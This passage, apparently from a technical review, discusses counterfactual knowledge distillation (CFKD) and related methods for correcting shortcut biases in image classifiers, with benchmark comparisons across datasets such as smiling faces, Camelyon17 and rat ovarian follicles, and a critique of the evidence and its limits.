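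A blinded test of StylEx could combine the better parts of these studies. Researchers would train several biased and clean classifiers, run StylEx on each, and shuffle the results. Participants would describe what each classifier seems to use, without a list of attributes to prompt them. The researchers would count how often participants named the planted artefact and how often they wrongly called a clean classifier biased, then compare both rates with those of a group that saw only a sorted grid of photographs. The artefacts should include a blurred background as well as a tag.

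The main obstacle would be the time needed to train the generators. Each takes about a week on the original hardware, so ten classifiers would take ten weeks, and the 200 needed for a single Explainer Divergence Score would take almost four years. Smaller images would shorten training but might remove the fine details that make StylEx worth testing. Recruiting participants would be less of an obstacle, since Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one method with their baseline would cost about £1,400.

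## Retraining classifiers with counterfactual images

Wevolver's article *Interactive StylEx system aims to unveil how a classifier operates* quotes Lang and Mosseri's suggestion to add training examples that "compensate for the biases our method reveals". For instance, if StylEx shows that an open mouth makes a classifier answer "dog", developers could add pictures of cats with open mouths, labelled "cat". *Explaining in Style* reports no experiment of this kind.

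Retraining also tests the diagnosis. If the classifier depended on open mouths, the added pictures should make it more accurate on real photographs of yawning cats. If accuracy doesn't improve, either the diagnosis was wrong or the added pictures were poor. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly added photographs of male nurses and female doctors, but they could find enough real ones. Generated images are most useful when real examples of a combination are scarce.

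### Asking a teacher whether the label changed

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, turned this idea into a procedure, CFKD for short. A later experiment used a classifier that separates smiling from unsmiling faces. The researchers had put a copyright tag on every photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces, so the classifier learned to use the tag. The current version of CFKD works like this:

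1. Take a photograph of an unsmiling person and edit it until the classifier answers "smiling". The edits come from SCE, one of the diffusion-based methods described earlier.
2. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, who decides whether the person is now smiling. The teacher can be a person or a second classifier.
3. If the person is smiling, the edit changed the right feature, and CFKD discards the image. If the tag became bolder while the mouth stayed the same, the image is a "false counterfactual". CFKD adds it to the training data with the label "not smiling".
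4. Do the same for many photographs of both classes, then retrain the classifier on the original and the added images.
5. Make new counterfactual images for the retrained classifier and repeat.

In one version of the experiment, the 800 training photographs include 392 unsmiling faces with a faint tag and 392 smiling faces with a bold tag, but only 8 unsmiling faces with a bold tag and 8 smiling faces with a faint one. If CFKD makes one false counterfactual from each of the 784 common photographs, both rare groups grow from 8 to 400, and the tag no longer predicts the label.

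The teacher only has to recognise a smile and doesn't need to know that the tag matters. CFKD can therefore correct a bias that nobody has identified, although someone who looks through the rejected images will probably notice what they have in common.

The 2023 version also added the images that the teacher accepted, with their new label. Delzer and Bender leave these images out because most of them belong to groups that are already large. In 2023, Bender and colleagues also continued each edit until the classifier gave the new label a probability of 0.8, since images on the border between two labels would hardly change the classifier.

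Ordinary validation images usually have the same bias as the training images, so CFKD uses feedback accuracy to determine when to stop. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactual images made from the validation set that the teacher accepts. In one test with a planted change in brightness, it rose with accuracy on unbiased images, while ordinary validation accuracy fell.

### Counting follicles in rat ovaries

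CFKD grew out of a project with the chemical company BASF on counting follicles in rat ovaries, which toxicologists do to test whether a chemical harms reproduction. A primordial follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells, and a growing one has more. The project's detector was accurate, but its heatmaps did not highlight these layers or show what the detector used instead.

Counterfactual images suggested that the classifier relied on follicle size, because the edits made the follicles larger or smaller without changing the layers. Growing follicles tend to be larger, so size predicts the label in most images. Nobody had introduced this bias deliberately, so it is one of the better examples of a counterfactual method revealing something that heatmaps had not. However, the researchers made the edits for a second classifier, which they had trained on masked images of single follicles. The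 case therefore doesn't prove that heatmaps and counterfactuals gave different results for the same network.

The researchers then acted as teachers for three rounds of 100 images each. Afterwards, the edits changed the granulosa cells instead of the size. The 2023 paper shows this change only in pictures, but later work measured the accuracy.

### Gains on five datasets

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested CFKD on five datasets and compared it with five other methods:

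- DiffAug alters training images with a diffusion model, without regard to the classifier's weaknesses.
- Group DRO, from Sagawa and colleagues' paper on Waterbirds, gives more weight during training to the groups with the largest errors.
- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- P-ClArC looks for a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers $a$ that corresponds to the misleading feature. It then removes differences along that direction by computing $a-v\,v^\top(a-z)$, where $z$ is a reference point and $v$ has length 1.
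- RR-ClArC finds the same kind of direction but retrains the network with a penalty, $\lambda(\nabla_a f\cdot v)^2$, which is large if the output $f$ changes along $v$.

Each of the four groups is a combination of label and misleading feature, such as unsmiling faces with a bold tag. The main measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. A classifier that used only the tag would get two groups right and two wrong, for an average of 50%.

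| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Before | CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | bright or dark square | brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | smiling or not | boldness of the tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond | blond or not | gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Camelyon17 | tumour or healthy tissue | colours typical of a hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
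| Follicles | growing or primordial | size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The first four datasets had 1,000 images each, and the misleading feature matched the label in 98% of the images. CFKD did best on four of the five datasets. The paper describes the margins as wide, but the lead for blond hair is only 1.6 percentage points.

The gains were also smaller for a classifier built on UNI, a large model already trained on microscope images of tissue. When the researchers trained only a final layer on UNI, CFKD raised the average group accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.6% to 75.2%, and DFR raised it to 73.6%. Developers who start from such models may therefore see smaller gains than those in the table.

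Bender and colleagues write that CFKD was at a disadvantage because Group DRO, DFR and both ClArC methods received perfect group labels. But in most of the experiments, CFKD also had help from an "oracle" teacher, a classifier trained on additional images without the planted correlation. Anyone who had those images could train the final classifier on them, as the 2023 paper acknowledges, so in practice the teacher would have to be a person. With four edits for each of 1,000 images, this person would have to judge 4,000 pairs, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds a pair. Someone who already knew about the tag could probably label the groups in 1,000 photographs much faster, so CFKD's main advantage is for biases that nobody has identified.

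### A comparison with very few rare images

In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four of these methods, leaving out DiffAug. They made the data scarce and skewed, as medical data often are. Except for the follicle dataset, each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. These datasets came in two versions. The symmetric version had two rare groups, such as unsmiling faces with a bold tag and smiling faces with a faint one. The asymmetric version had only one, because the misleading feature was evenly split in the other class.

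The next table shows each network's accuracy on the group where it did worst, usually a rare one. Every method except CFKD received the correct group labels.

| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
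| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

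CFKD was the most consistent method by average group accuracy, coming first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. Its lead is smaller in this table, where it came first four times and RR-ClArC three times. A successfully corrected classifier may still do badly on rare cases. On the symmetric smiling dataset, CFKD gave the best result, but the classifier was right only about half the time on the worst group.

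Some design choices probably put the other methods at a disadvantage. DFR's developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but here DFR used 32 images from the training set. The network already usually classified nearly all of these correctly, so DFR had little to learn from them. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 372 images. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to correct one that was already trained. Delzer and Bender made these choices so that every method would start with the same biased network and the same data.

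Bender is also an author of both earlier CFKD papers, and Delzer co-wrote the one from 2025. The comparison is presented as a reproducibility study, but its CFKD scores on the five datasets from the 2025 paper match that paper's scores to the decimal, so they probably come from the same runs. Some of the other figures changed. For the follicles, the uncorrected network's average group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.5%, and DFR's rose from 73.3% to 82.7%. This reduces CFKD's gain from 18.0 to 11.4 percentage points and its lead over the next-best method from 4.1 to 1.2. A comparison by researchers who had no part in developing CFKD would be much stronger evidence.

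### Finding the groups by clustering heatmaps

Group DRO, DFR and both ClArC methods need labels showing which images have the misleading feature. People can't supply these labels if they don't suspect the tag. Delzer and Bender therefore reran the four methods with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues had used to discover the blue border around aeroplanes.

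SpRAy makes a heatmap $h_i$ for every image and computes how similar each pair of heatmaps is, for example with

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical heatmaps get a similarity of 1 and very different ones get nearly 0. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the heatmaps differ more. SpRAy usually keeps only the links between each heatmap and its nearest neighbours. It then computes eigenvectors from the table of links and uses them to give each heatmap a short list of numbers. Closely linked heatmaps get similar lists. A clustering program can group these lists, or a person can view them as points on a two-dimensional map and circle the groups. Ideally, the heatmaps in one group are centred on the mouth and those in the other on the tag.

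This worked well only for the squares. In the symmetric smiling dataset, SpRAy's rare group of unsmiling faces had 30 images, but only six belonged there. SpRAy found no usable groups for blond hair, where the misleading feature, gender, shows in many parts of the face. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the bias could have found the same groups.

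SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by something other than the planted bias. In Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all of healthy tissue. For blond hair, it often grouped the faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they were looking for the planted bias, but the classifiers may have relied on the bars and backgrounds, in which case SpRAy had found biases that nobody planted. Delzer and Bender did not test this, although they could have changed the background colour and measured the effect on the classifier's score.

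Wrong labels can make a corrected network less accurate than the uncorrected one. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

### Choosing a network with two validation images

Developers usually try many settings and keep the network that does best on the validation images. If a rare group has only two validation images, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that gets 30% of such images right has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 100 settings that all produce networks this inaccurate, and their errors are independent, about nine networks will score 100% on the group even though they get most such images wrong.

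The effect was visible even when the labels were nearly perfect. On the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC reached an average group accuracy of 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's slightly worse ones. Better labels should not lower the accuracy, so the difference probably comes from which network happened to do well on a few validation images. On the follicles, the network selected for P-ClArC scored 76.6% on the test images, but another network, which differed only in how the method computed the direction $v$, would have scored 81.1%.

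CFKD avoids part of this problem because it calculates feedback accuracy from counterfactual images made from the whole validation set, so it doesn't need real images of the rare combination. However, feedback accuracy depends on the teacher being right.

### Does an improvement confirm the diagnosis?

The DiffAug results suggest that extra images alone probably don't fully explain why a classifier improves after retraining. DiffAug used the same diffusion model as CFKD but did not target the classifier's weaknesses. It raised average group accuracy to 54.9% on the squares and 63.1% on the smiling faces, and changed nothing on the other three datasets. Bender and colleagues also showed that the teacher's answers matter. When they used a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random on the squares, the classifier's accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

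The improvement may not come from removing the bias the auditor was targeting. In 2025 experiments, CFKD also improved classifiers when the planted correlation was zero, and the researchers infer that it had removed other, unknown biases. But the oracle, CFKD's teacher, had learned from better data than the classifier, and its judgements could have passed on some of that knowledge. RR-ClArC, which has no teacher, improved classifiers about as much after an extensive search of its settings, so tuning may also explain some of the improvement.

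Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, applied CFKD to data in which one label is much rarer than the other. They argue that a classifier with few examples of the rare label can mistake a coincidence for a rule. If an irrelevant feature is present in half of all images, the chance that all $n$ examples of the rare label agree on it is $2^{1-n}$. For five examples, this is 1 in 16, and an image has many irrelevant features. With 100 examples of the rare label and ten times as many of the other, CFKD raised the F1 score for smiling faces from 77.6% to 89.6%. (F1 combines the share of rare cases found with the share of alarms that are correct.)

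The formula can't explain this large gain, because the chance of a perfect coincidence among 100 examples is practically zero. The classifier may have relied on weaker coincidences or real correlations, or it may have benefited from the oracle's better training data. An auditor who wants to confirm a specific diagnosis should therefore check which images the retrained classifier labels more accurately. If the tag was the problem, most of the gain should be on real photographs in which the tag and the smile disagree.

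### Biased teachers and flawed edits

A teacher with the same bias as the classifier will approve the wrong edits. Suppose a classifier treats glasses as a sign of age, and an edit adds glasses to a young face. A teacher who shares this bias may label the edited face "old". The current version of CFKD would then discard the image and leave the bias in place. The 2023 version would add the image with that label and make the bias stronger. In both cases feedback accuracy would be high, because the teacher and the classifier agree.

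In 2023, Bender and colleagues wrote that CFKD is in principle as robust to a teacher's mistakes as ordinary training is to wrong labels. This is reasonable for occasional random mistakes, but people who share a false assumption will all make the same mistake, and consulting more of them won't correct it.

For some tasks, no teacher can say whether an edit changes the correct label. A doctor can say that eyeliner doesn't change a patient's haemoglobin, so CFKD could help with that bias. But if an edit makes the eyelid margin paler, no doctor can tell from the picture whether the patient's blood sugar is now high, and nobody can test it because the edited image doesn't show a real patient. CFKD therefore works best where people already know which features should matter.

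Retraining also requires good edits. When Bender and colleagues replaced SCE with DiME, retraining lowered the classifier's average group accuracy on Camelyon17 from 55.3% to 48.4%. ACE, another diffusion-based method, did almost as well as SCE on the smiling faces (79.4% versus 79.6%) but brought no improvement on the squares or Camelyon17.

A generator may also be unable to change one attribute without changing another. For example, it may lift the corners of the mouth when it makes the tag bolder. The teacher may then see a smile and reject the image as a training example, so the rare group doesn't grow. If the lift is slight, the teacher may decide that the person still isn't smiling. CFKD then adds a faint smile with the label "not smiling", which teaches the classifier to ignore part of the feature it should use. Generated images can also have faint traces of the editing. If most of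 the added images have the same label, the classifier could learn to use those traces as a new shortcut.

These faults can be hard to find. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not tell what was wrong from the edited images because they lacked the expertise to know what a correct edit of the tissue should look like. They knew that the correction had failed only because they had 1,700 real test images for each group. A developer with a handful of rare images would do better to keep some of them for testing, even though the classifier could also learn from them.
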